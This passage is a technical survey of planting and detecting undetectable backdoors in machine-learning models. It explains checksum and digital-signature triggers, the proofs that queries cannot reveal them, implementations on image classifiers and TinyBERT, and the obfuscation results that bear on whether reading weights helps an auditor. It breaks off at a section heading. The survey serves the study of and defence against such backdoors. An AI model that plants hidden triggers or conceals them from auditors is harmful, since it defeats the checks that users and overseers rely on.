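# White-box and black-box detection of backdoors in machine-learning models: theory and known separations

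## Backdoors, kinds of access, and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output by altering the input. A dishonest trainer can plant one, and so can anyone able to modify the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before it reaches its users. The altered input, or the alteration itself, is called the trigger, and the secret needed to make triggers is called the backdoor key. On all other inputs, the model behaves like an honestly trained one, or closely enough that ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor.

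An auditor looking for backdoors has either black-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor gets the full description of the model, including its architecture and weights. Auditors with white-box access do far better at detecting some backdoors. For others, cryptographers have proved, under assumptions that most of their field accepts, that even an auditor with white-box access does hardly better than guessing.

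### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. To check it, the bank holds back some labelled data, runs the classifier on it and counts the errors. This check takes little computation, and Snoogle can hardly cheat on it.

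But a random sample of typical customers contains almost no unusual inputs. Snoogle can build the classifier so that a tiny change to any profile, say in the least significant bits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) retells the story with a consultancy whose clients make small adjustments to their stated salary or address. In both versions, the classifier passes the bank's accuracy test.

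The other checks available to the bank depend partly on why it outsourced the training. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two cases. A company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data, lets the contractor choose the network, and can only try out the finished model. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computing power specifies the network and the training procedure, then examines the weights it gets back. The second company also knows how its model should have been trained, and the formal definition relies heavily on that knowledge.

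Before 2022, researchers studied hidden backdoors mostly by experiment. Someone would publish an attack, someone else would publish a detector that exploited the traces it left, and the next attack would suppress those traces. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked without a theory of why. Ending this cycle requires ruling out every feasible detector, including those not yet invented, and that requires a definition of "undetectable".

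### Three algorithms

The definition of Goldwasser and colleagues involves three algorithms. The honest one, Train, takes labelled samples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h₀, which labels each input +1 or −1 (approve or refuse). The dishonest one, Backdoor, also takes samples from D, but it returns two things: a classifier h₁ and a backdoor key bk. The last, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′ such that

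‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h₁(x′) = −h₁(x).

For every x in a specified set of inputs, Activate must produce a new input within a small distance γ of x that the classifier labels differently. If the model outputs a number instead of a label, Activate also takes a target value and must bring the model's output close to it.

These conditions don't require the backdoor to be hidden. Kalavasis and colleagues give a crude example that satisfies them, a program that checks the least significant bits of the input for a password. If it finds the password, it follows the instruction written next to it. Otherwise, it runs the original classifier. But anyone who reads the code can see the password check, and anyone who learns the password can use it on their own inputs.

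Undetectability fixes the first defect, and non-replicability fixes the second. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues formalize this by requiring that whatever an outsider can achieve after requesting many triggered inputs, some other outsider can achieve almost as often from the model alone. They use a comparison because a model may have weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. If the definition required that outsiders never find a small input change that flips the model's answer, perhaps no model could satisfy it.

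### Undetectable compared with what?

A backdoor is undetectable *with respect to Train* if, for every data distribution, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. The definition mentions Train because whether a network's parameters look suspicious to an auditor depends on which parameters honest training tends to produce. The clean reference is the distribution of honestly trained models with which the auditor compares a suspect model.

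The clean reference is the first thing to look for in any theorem about undetectable backdoors, because it determines what an auditor would find suspicious. Obfuscated programs, which are scrambled to make their workings unreadable, are an example. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had earlier built a malicious model inside an obfuscated program. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a model does not meet their definition of undetectable, because natural training algorithms do not produce obfuscated programs and an auditor would notice. Kalavasis and colleagues instead take as their honest baseline a company that trains a network and then obfuscates it to protect its intellectual property, so an auditor would expect to see an obfuscated model.

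Undetectability also requires that if Train returns accurate classifiers, Backdoor does too, since otherwise the auditor could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy. This is why the backdoored loan classifier passes the bank's validation test. It also means that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare under D.

Someone who downloads a pre-trained model from a public repository has only one set of weights, which does not determine a distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) therefore constructs a clean reference distribution. It requires only that every model in the distribution be "functionally clean", meaning that the model does its task and contains no planted trigger, whether or not any real training run would have produced it. This standard is looser than the 2022 one, and it is debatable whether an auditor should care about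 a comparison with this reference.

### Advantage, and how small is small enough

A distinguisher is an algorithm A that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

|Pr[A(h₀) = 1] − Pr[A(h₁) = 1]|,

where the probabilities run over the randomness in training and in A itself. Suppose that A raises the alarm on 60% of backdoored models and on 10% of clean ones. Its advantage is 0.5. An algorithm that always raises the alarm catches every backdoor and has an advantage of zero. Choudhary and colleagues express the same quantity as a game, in which a challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over a clean or a backdoored model and the distinguisher guesses which. The advantage is then |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|. The distinguisher in the example guesses right 75% of the time, which again gives 0.5.

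The theorems only concern efficient distinguishers, meaning those that run in polynomial time. The number of steps they take grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Cryptographers call n the security parameter, and one can think of it roughly as the length of the secret. An algorithm that tries all 2ⁿ possible keys is not efficient, and at n = 200 no computer could finish running it.

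An advantage is negligible, written n^(−ω(1)), if for every polynomial p it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The standard is this strict because repeating a test can amplify a small advantage. If a test has an advantage of 1/√n on a single model, an auditor can reach a fairly confident verdict by running it on the order of n independent models from the same source. A negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

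Some papers use a weaker standard than negligible advantage. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage tend to zero as the network grows wider. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also accept a vanishing advantage, and they give an efficient test against their own construction. The test's advantage shrinks too slowly to be negligible.

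What they get in exchange is a guarantee against auditors with unlimited computing time. The relevant measure is total variation distance, which for two probability densities ρ₀ and ρ₁ is

½ ∫ |ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)| dx.

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap, and it equals the largest advantage that any test, however slow, could achieve. Bogdanov and colleagues call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the full descriptions of clean and backdoored models tends to zero. If a backdoor is only computationally undetectable, this distance may be close to 1. An auditor with unlimited time could then find the backdoor, perhaps by trying every key, and the guarantee is only that the search takes too long.

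### Three levels of access

With advantage in hand, Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability, which differ in what the distinguisher gets to see.

- **White-box.** The distinguisher receives the complete description of the model, for instance every weight and connection of a neural network. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if |Pr[A(h₀) = 1] − Pr[A(h₁) = 1]| is negligible for every polynomial-time A.
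- **Black-box.** The distinguisher may only query the model, on inputs of its own choosing. Writing A^h for an algorithm that can query h, the condition is |Pr[A^h₀ = 1] − Pr[A^h₁ = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).
- **Statistic access.** The distinguisher sees only averages over the data distribution. For every question q in some permitted class, |E[q(h₀(X), Y)] − E[q(h₁(X), Y)]| ≤ ε, where X is a random input and Y its true label.

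The bank's validation test belongs to the last level. Its q equals 1 when the classifier misclassifies a customer and 0 otherwise, so the average of q is the error rate. The 2022 paper includes this level for completeness, but its main theorems are about the other two.

White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability because an auditor who holds the weights can run the model on any input, and so can reproduce in polynomial time every query that a black-box distinguisher would make. A distinguisher that succeeded with queries would also succeed with the weights, which white-box undetectability rules out. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, give the same reason for calling the white-box guarantee strictly stronger.

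The converse can fail, because a description may contain information that no feasible number of queries would reveal. In the password program, for example, if the password is a random 128-bit string, an auditor limited to queries would have to guess one string out of 2¹²⁸, while a reader of the code can see the check in full. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature, which also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

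### One-way functions and proof by reduction

No one can currently prove that a detection problem is out of reach for every efficient algorithm, so cryptographers start from assumptions. The most basic is the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be very hard. Any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures, in which the holder of a private key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but not forge them. The 2022 black-box result needs only such signatures, so it assumes only that one-way functions exist.

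The theorem follows from the assumption by a reduction, which shows that any successful detector could be used to solve the problem believed to be hard. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a batch of numbers is pure random noise or noise with a faint pattern planted in it. To solve it, one uses the batch as the random weights of a network, carries out the rest of the training as usual, and runs the detector on the result. Noise yields a clean model and the pattern yields a backdoored one, so the detector's answer also serves as an answer to the original problem. This procedure has the same advantage at spotting patterns as the detector has at spotting backdoors, so if spotting patterns is infeasible, detecting the backdoors must be as well. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain their main white-box result with a reduction from problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high-dimensional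 space), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The guarantee from such a theorem holds only if its assumption is true. It is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes behavior as n grows, so by itself it does not establish whether the particular network on a bank's server is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

### Three jobs that all go by "detection"

People use the phrase "detecting a backdoor" for three different tasks.

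| Task | What the auditor has | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a model | The model, or the ability to query it | A correct verdict on whether it contains a backdoor |
| Finding a trigger | The same | An input that activates the backdoor |
| Flagging an input | The model and one particular input, at run time | A correct verdict on whether that input is a trigger |

The definitions of undetectability concern flagging a model, but in practice many detectors do this by looking for a trigger. Choudhary and colleagues describe the usual method as reverse-engineering a candidate trigger and testing whether it works suspiciously well. Neural Cleanse, for example, computes for each class a small change that pushes inputs into that class, and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small change.

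A model can be flagged as backdoored without finding a trigger. A reader of the password program can flag it without running it. The code of the signature-based backdoor also reveals the mechanism, but no efficient procedure finds a trigger, even given the code. A failed search for triggers therefore does not show that a model is clean, or even that it is impossible to flag.

Flagging an input at run time differs from both because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to submit a triggered input, which gives the defender an extra piece of evidence to inspect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender has to judge a model without any particular input. They argue that run-time detection is enough when the attacker gets only one opportunity to modify the model,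 since the defender then effectively moves last. The bank may still catch the first cleaned profile that comes in, even if it can't tell whether its classifier has a backdoor.

### Planted backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Triggered inputs often fit this description. Ordinary networks also have plenty of adversarial examples that nobody planted, which raises the question of what Snoogle gains by planting a backdoor.

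Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between planted backdoors and naturally occurring adversarial examples. First, anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, but exploiting a backdoor requires the key. Second, a training method that eliminates adversarial examples doesn't protect against backdoors, because a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that looks exactly like that method's output but has an adversarial example close to every input. Third, verifying that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm isn't enough, because in their white-box constructions the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Fourth, backdoors require much smaller changes to the input. For inputs with d coordinates, natural adversarial examples require a change of size about √d, while planted ones require about d^ε for some small ε. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these sizes are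 100 and roughly 2.5, ignoring constants.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by what the attacker searches for. An attacker making an adversarial example takes the model as given and looks for an input similar to the original, while an attacker planting a backdoor looks for a model whose outputs are similar to the original model's.

The 2022 definition of undetectability does not require the key to give its holder any power that outsiders lack. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the lattice-based white-box construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still stands, but Bogdanov and colleagues add a further requirement. They measure a backdoor's strength as a ratio comparing what the key holder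 can do with the best that an efficient outsider can do, and they count the backdoor as meaningful only if this ratio exceeds 1, which means that the key holder does better.

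## Backdoors that queries miss and the code reveals

Goldwasser and colleagues turn the idea of a hidden password check into two backdoors that work on any classifier. The simpler one replaces the password with a checksum and needs no unproven assumption, while the other uses a digital signature. Neither requires the training data, so a dishonest supplier can add either backdoor to a finished model.

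### A checksum beside the network

Start with a trained network N whose inputs have d coordinates. The attacker picks a number n much smaller than d, divides the coordinates into n blocks of roughly equal size, and draws a secret string v of n random bits. Each block of an input has a parity, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of non-negative coordinates and 0 if it contains an even number. An input x passes the checksum if all n parities match the secret:

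c(x) = 1 exactly when parity(block i of x) = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

The backdoored network N′ computes this check in parallel with N and feeds both results into a switch, called a multiplexer. The multiplexer outputs N(x) if the check fails and the sign of one designated input coordinate, x_out, if it succeeds. Anyone who knows v can therefore make the check succeed and choose the output by setting the sign of x_out.

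A neural network can do all of this because a single threshold unit can act as a logic gate. A unit that adds two bits and fires when the sum reaches 2 computes AND. Similar units compute OR and NOT, and layers of them can compute any Boolean function.

To trigger the backdoor on a given input, the key holder first sets the sign of x_out to the desired answer. They then go through the blocks and, wherever the parity is wrong, flip the sign of one other coordinate. Suppose n = 3, each block has four coordinates, and v = 101. Writing 1 for a non-negative coordinate and 0 for a negative one, let the input be

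1011 | 0010 | 1100,

with x_out in first position. The key holder wants a negative answer and flips x_out, which spoils the parity of the first block, so they flip a second coordinate there. The other two blocks each need one flip. The result is

0111 | 0000 | 0100,

which has parities 1, 0 and 1. This took four flips, and in general n + 1 are always enough. No coordinate changes its magnitude, so if the inputs have a bounded range, no single change can be enormous.

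For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528. With n = 128, a trigger changes at most 129 of those values, or less than 0.1%. A loan application, by contrast, has only a few fields, so to get more than n coordinates, the attacker would have to treat the individual bits of the name, address and amounts as coordinates.

### Counting queries

Any fixed input x has exactly one string of block parities, and it passes the checksum only if v equals that string. The attacker drew v uniformly from 2ⁿ possibilities, so this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the bank validates the classifier on a million customer records, the probability that at least one passes the checksum is at most 10⁶/2ⁿ.

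An auditor can do something cleverer than testing random customers and choose each query in light of the earlier answers. This turns out not to help. Imagine running the auditor against the clean network N, with its random choices fixed in advance. It makes some list of queries x₁, …, x_q, and this list cannot depend on v, because N has nothing to do with v. Now run the same auditor against N′. As long as no query passes the checksum, N′ returns the same answers as N, so the auditor makes the same queries and reaches the same verdict. The two runs can diverge only if v is one of the q parity strings on the list. Therefore

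|Pr[A^N = 1] − Pr[A^N′ = 1]| ≤ q/2ⁿ.

In effect, each query is one guess at an n-bit password. An input with 127 of 128 parities right produces the same output as an input with none right, so the auditor can't tell when a guess is close.

If n = 128, an auditor that makes a billion queries a second for a century makes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ queries. Since 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the auditor's chance of hitting the trigger set is about 10⁻²⁰.

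This bound needs no cryptographic assumption, not even that one-way functions exist. It limits only the number of queries, so it holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power and a copy of the original network N.

The protection disappears once the auditor can read the network. The blocks, the switch and v are all visible in the wiring, and the auditor can use them to make triggers for any input. Snoogle's customers could make triggers nearly as well without the code. A customer who knows how the attacker divided the coordinates can read v from the parities of a single triggered input. A customer who doesn't know can collect many triggered inputs, which all satisfy the same n linear equations modulo 2, and recover the equations from them.

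### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces the private key sk and the public key vk, Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m, and Verify takes vk, m and σ and accepts or rejects.

The construction needs *strongly unforgeable* signature schemes. Suppose an efficient forger has the public key and can request signatures on any messages it likes. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every such forger has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it did not receive. A new valid signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery.

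To keep the notation simple, suppose that inputs are strings of d bits. (For real-valued inputs, the signs of the coordinates can carry the bits.) Split each input into three parts (w, y, σ), where σ is the last n bits, y is the single bit before them, and w is everything else. Given a clean model h₀, the attacker generates a key pair and builds

h₁(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,
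h₁(w, y, σ) = h₀(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. Whoever holds it can force the answer +1 on an input by setting y = 0, signing the message (w, y), and writing the signature over the last n bits. Setting y = 1 instead forces −1. Either way, at most n + 1 bits change and w stays the same. In the loan example, w would contain the applicant's real details, and the signature would sit in digits that make no practical difference to the application.

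An efficient auditor cannot find this backdoor with queries. The models h₀ and h₁ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so if an auditor distinguishes them with advantage ε, then with probability at least ε one of its queries contains such a signature. A forger given vk can then build h₁, run the auditor on it, check each query with Verify, and output the first valid pair. The forger succeeds with probability at least ε without requesting any signatures. Since the scheme is unforgeable, ε must be negligible.

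The same argument covers someone who reads the code, because the forger already has everything that reading h₁ reveals about the backdoor, including vk and the whole verification circuit. An efficient reader who could find even one input on which h₁ and h₀ differ would have forged a signature. So an auditor with the code can be certain that there is a backdoor and can state exactly what activates it, but cannot produce an input that does. The auditor can recognize a triggered input when one arrives by running Verify on it.

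Inputs that are computationally hard to find can also serve a benign purpose. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier built classifiers that have adversarial examples but are robust in practice, because no efficient attacker can find those examples.

### Why triggered inputs don't help outsiders make more

The signature construction is also non-replicable. The definition of non-replicability compares two outsiders, one who can request triggered inputs and one who has only the model. Each tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model labels differently.

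The proof shows how the second outsider can imitate the first. The second outsider generates a fresh key pair (sk′, vk′), replaces vk in the model's code with vk′, and runs the first outsider's strategy on the altered model, using sk′ to make any triggered inputs the strategy requests. The resulting pair cannot contain a newly signed input, since that would be a forgery. Its two labels must therefore differ because of a weakness in h₀ itself, so the pair works just as well against the original model and the requested triggers did not help to find it.

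The proof needs a small repair to the definition in the 2022 paper. The definition forbids the outsider from reusing a requested triggered input as the second member of the pair, but not as the first. An outsider could request one triggered input, list it first, and list the unaltered original second. The two inputs are close and have different labels, so this would count as a success even though the outsider has made nothing new. With the restriction extended to both members, the proof works.

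The construction's signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable. Otherwise an outsider might turn one valid signature into another for the same message, which would give them a new triggered input. The signed message must also include the bit y. If it did not, anyone holding a triggered input could change the part that selects the output, keep the signature, and get the opposite answer, as Van Harskamp (2025) explains in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis at Radboud University.

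The proof also requires the verification key to be visible in the code, because the second outsider has to find and replace it. A backdoor whose circuit is hidden from readers of the code would need a different proof. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Obfuscating the circuit is the natural approach to try.

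### What the separation assumes about honest models

For a fixed construction of this kind, a distinguisher that reads the code is simple to write. The wiring of the verification circuit is the same in every backdoored model, apart from the numbers that encode vk. The distinguisher searches the network's description for this wiring and a switch that can override the classifier, and outputs 1 if it finds both. It flags every backdoored model, so if honest training produces a matching circuit with probability p, the distinguisher's advantage is 1 − p.

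If one-way functions exist and Train never produces a verification circuit, then there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect with more than negligible advantage by querying the model, but that an efficient algorithm can detect with advantage 1 by reading the weights. The checksum backdoor gives a similar separation without assuming one-way functions. It requires that Train never produce a checksum circuit, and the bound on the advantage from queries is q/2ⁿ. The gap between querying and reading therefore does not depend on cryptography, which is there to keep outsiders from using the backdoor.

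The condition on Train is plausible for a network trained by gradient descent in a standard architecture, because a signature verifier is a large piece of exact logic and there is no reason for training on loan data to produce one. If the bank specified the architecture itself, it would hardly need the distinguisher, because the verifier requires units and connections that are not in its specification. Detection is harder if the bank left everything to Snoogle, since the bank then has to guess what Snoogle's honest models look like.

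There are also honest reasons to put a verifier in a model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, propose three of them:

- **Watermarking.** The owner sets up the model to give prearranged wrong labels on certain images when they come with valid signatures. A third-party auditor who holds the signatures can then show that a suspicious copy belongs to the owner.
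- **Authentication.** Users without a valid key get useless answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, accuracy with a wrong key was 9.91%, about what guessing would achieve.
- **Tracing leaks.** Each licensed user gets a copy with its own key and its own set of prearranged labels, so a leaked copy identifies the user it came from.

The watermarked model has the same main parts as the backdoored one: a classifier, a verifier, and a switch that overrides the classifier when a signature is valid. The distinguisher's advantage would fall to 0.5 if half of all honest vendors shipped models with this circuit, and to zero if all of them did.

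If honest vendors used exactly the circuit in h₁, each with a freshly generated key pair, clean and backdoored models would have identical distributions, and no analysis of the code could distinguish them. The only difference would be what the holder of sk intends to sign. By the formal definition, the backdoor would be white-box undetectable, even statistically, though nothing hides the circuit. The auditor could instead change the clean reference and reject every model whose output someone else's key can override. This policy is reasonable, but it also rejects the honest watermarks. The authentication design is easier to distinguish from a backdoor because a valid signature gives access to the ordinary classifier instead of overriding it.

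### Signature backdoors in running systems

Ngo and colleagues also implemented the attack on image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where people can't see the difference. The message contains text the attacker chooses and the image's true label. A decoder extracts the message and signature, a separate program verifies the signature, and a switch replaces the network's answer with a wrong one if the signature is valid.

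They tested this backdoor on ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network. A valid signature reduced accuracy from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10, and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet, which has many more and larger images. A signature embedded even one pixel out of place left accuracy at the clean level. The experiments assume that the attacker controls the raw image. Anything that alters the image's low-order bits before it reaches the model, such as lossy compression, would probably disable the trigger.

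The signature must also be short enough to fit in the image. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512 bits, which fit easily into the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, produces about 19,000 bits, too many for CIFAR-10. Ngo and colleagues therefore used Dilithium2 only on ImageNet, where its signature takes up roughly 13% of the color values of a 224 × 224 image.

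Decoding such a long signature is slow. With Dilithium2 and ResNet-18, it took up to 25.8 times as long as running the clean network. The ratio was lower for larger networks, and the decoding could probably run in parallel. But the published algorithm looks for a signature in every input, so ordinary users would face the delay too. The theorem about queries assumes that the auditor sees only outputs, so it does not cover the evidence available to an auditor who times the responses and knows roughly how long a ResNet-18 should take.

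Van Harskamp had already built signature backdoors for a language model by March 2025, although Ngo and colleagues describe their later study as the first of its kind. He used TinyBERT, a small model that here scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The plain version of his backdoor treats the last 256 characters of the input as a signature made with RSA, a long-established scheme. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change, because the original model still handles them. The clean model took 0.4873 seconds on a small batch of sentence pairs and the backdoored one took 0.4601. Since the backdoored model does extra work, its faster time must be noise, which suggests that verification adds almost no time here.

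However, a person reading the input would notice its triggers, which look like 256 characters of gibberish after a sentence. A change of n + 1 coordinates is small only relative to a long input, and sentences are short.

The thesis also shows how easily two of an auditor's tasks, finding a triggered input and flagging a backdoored model, can be confused. Van Harskamp defines a backdoor as white-box undetectable if an observer with full access cannot feasibly find a triggered input. The plain RSA version would meet this definition, since reading the code does not help anyone sign. Yet he correctly says that a reader can easily detect this backdoor, because the verifier is a clearly separate function in the code. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability in terms of flagging the model, so under their definition the backdoor is only black-box undetectable.

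He then built a second version that is harder to spot, using the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar signature scheme. Verification in this scheme is almost entirely matrix operations, so it can look like part of a neural network. Like most signature schemes, it signs a short, fixed-length hash of the message, so he had to implement the hash function as a network too. This version took 3.2369 seconds, more than six times as long as the clean model, and the hash network took 2.2168 seconds of that.

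The disguise may also have made the hash less secure, and non-replicability depends on this hash. The published hash network that van Harskamp started from collapsed to zero for certain values, which made it easy to construct different messages with the same hash. Such messages share a signature, so an outsider could create a new triggered input by transferring the signature from one message to another. He excluded those values and found no further collapse in his tests, but that is much weaker support than decades of attacks on standard hash functions provide.

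Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a more economical disguise, based on a lattice signature scheme. Verifying one of its signatures means checking whether several weighted sums are multiples of a number q. Since sin(πz/q) is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q, a network with sine units can perform the check in four layers:

1. Multiply every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. Form the weighted sums and apply the sine.
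3. Test whether each result is close to zero.
4. Combine the tests with a single AND.

Adding this circuit does not deepen a classifier that already has four or more layers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the result looks more like a naturally trained network than an ordinary verifier would, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. A reader who knows the design can still look for the circuit's first layer, which consists of identical AND gates, one for every pairing of a message bit with a signature bit.

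## Obfuscation: when reading the code tells no more than queries

A reader of the code can spot the signature backdoor because the attacker doesn't hide the verification circuit. A more careful attacker would rewrite the model so that it works as before but a reader can learn nothing from its code that they couldn't learn from queries. Cryptographers call this kind of rewriting obfuscation, and they have worked out in some detail how much it can hide.

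### Programs as sealed boxes

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) define an obfuscator as an efficient, randomized compiler O that turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function. O must also satisfy the "virtual black box" property, which means that anything someone can efficiently compute from the code of O(P), they could also efficiently compute by querying P.

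If every supplier used an obfuscator like this on its models before shipping them, white-box access would give a detector no advantage over black-box access. If a distinguisher could tell O(h₀) from O(h₁) by reading the code, another algorithm could tell h₀ from h₁ with queries alone. Every black-box undetectable backdoor, including the signature backdoor, would therefore become white-box undetectable.

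Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its code reveals only what queries would. Their proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's code can use it as an input, while someone limited to queries cannot.

Let α and β be random n-bit strings. Program C outputs β on input α and 0 on every other input. Program Z always outputs 0. Program D takes the code of another program as input, runs that program on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query the programs cannot efficiently tell whether they have C and D or Z and D. A query to the first program distinguishes C from Z only if the query is α, and a program written without knowledge of α and β passes D's test with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But someone who has the code can feed the first program to D, which outputs 1 for C and 0 for Z.

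How an obfuscator scrambles C does not matter, because D only runs the program it receives, and every program that computes the same function as C passes the test.

An extra input bit that selects between C and D merges them into a single program. Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) are harder to handle because they have a fixed number of inputs, so an obfuscated circuit may be too big to fit into its own input. The proof therefore lets the reader evaluate the circuit gate by gate on encrypted values, which requires one-way functions. In the final version, a reader can reconstruct the entire original source code from any program that computes the function, while queries do not reveal even one particular bit of it.

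C and Z differ on a single input, so C is in effect a very small backdoor. The distinguisher for the signature backdoor checks for particular wiring, which an attacker might disguise, but an attacker cannot disguise C when D comes with it.

The impossibility result also covers obfuscators that only approximately preserve the function. If factoring is hard, it covers circuits made of a constant number of layers of threshold gates, which are simple neural networks. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample is somewhat contrived. It relies on running programs supplied as input, which a loan classifier does not need to do. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but an attacker only needs one that works for a particular backdoored model.

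### Does code help with ordinary questions about a function?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Barak and colleagues conjectured a scaled-down version, in which any property of a function that an efficient algorithm can decide from a circuit can also be decided efficiently by querying the function, given only an upper bound on the circuit's size. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) call this the Black-Box Hypothesis in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*.

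For some properties, the Black-Box Hypothesis is obviously right. Checking whether f(00…0) = f(11…1) takes two queries, so nobody needs the circuit. With queries alone, checking whether f ever outputs 1 takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries for n input bits. With the circuit, this is the circuit satisfiability problem, for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm or proved that none exists. The hypothesis implies that there is no such algorithm, so proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

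Disproving it may be just as hard. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is easy, and they prove part of this. Suppose that an efficient algorithm decides some property from circuits. Suppose also that some function f with a fairly small circuit is highly sensitive, in the sense that there are exponentially many inputs at which flipping f's output would change the algorithm's verdict. One can then use the algorithm to test whether any circuit K is satisfiable:

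1. Modify K so that, if it is satisfiable, it outputs 1 on exactly one input (a standard randomized method does this with reasonable probability).
2. Move that input to a random position.
3. Flip f's output wherever the modified K outputs 1, and run the algorithm on the result.

If K is unsatisfiable, f and the verdict stay the same. If K is satisfiable, f changes at one random input, which may be one of the sensitive ones. With further work to raise the success rate, this method gives much smaller circuits for satisfiability than complexity theorists expect to exist.

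The altered f has a backdoor with exactly one trigger. An auditor who could always tell from the code whether someone had changed a function at a single point could therefore solve satisfiability.

An auditor may still be able to detect a backdoor. The hypothesis concerns properties of the function itself, while an auditor may use anything in the code, such as a leftover signature verifier. The auditor also only has to separate two particular kinds of model, which is easier than classifying every possible circuit. Barak and colleagues used their unobfuscatable programs to show that, for restricted tasks of this sort, the hypothesis is false if one-way functions exist.

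### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An indistinguishability obfuscator preserves a circuit's function, and for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function,

|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]|

is negligible for every polynomial-time A.

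For example, "x AND y" computes the same function as "NOT (NOT x OR NOT y)". If we pad the first circuit to the size of the second and obfuscate both, no efficient reader can tell which is which. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by going through all circuits in a fixed order and outputting the first one that computes the right function, which would be the same for both. Doing it efficiently is much harder, but Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 that it is possible under cryptographic assumptions that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as well-founded.

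Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) prevents a reader of the obfuscated circuit from telling which of the equivalent circuits it came from. It does not guarantee that any particular fact stays hidden. If every circuit for a function reveals a secret, the obfuscated one does too, which is why iO is compatible with the impossibility result.

Applying iO to the signature backdoor is therefore not enough to hide it. The clean model h₀ and the backdoored model h₁ are different functions because they give different outputs on triggered inputs, so the guarantee does not apply to them. This holds even though nobody can efficiently find a triggered input without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues recognized this in 2022. They thought that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without breaking the classifier, but that iO was too weak to give white-box undetectability.

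### A check that no input can pass

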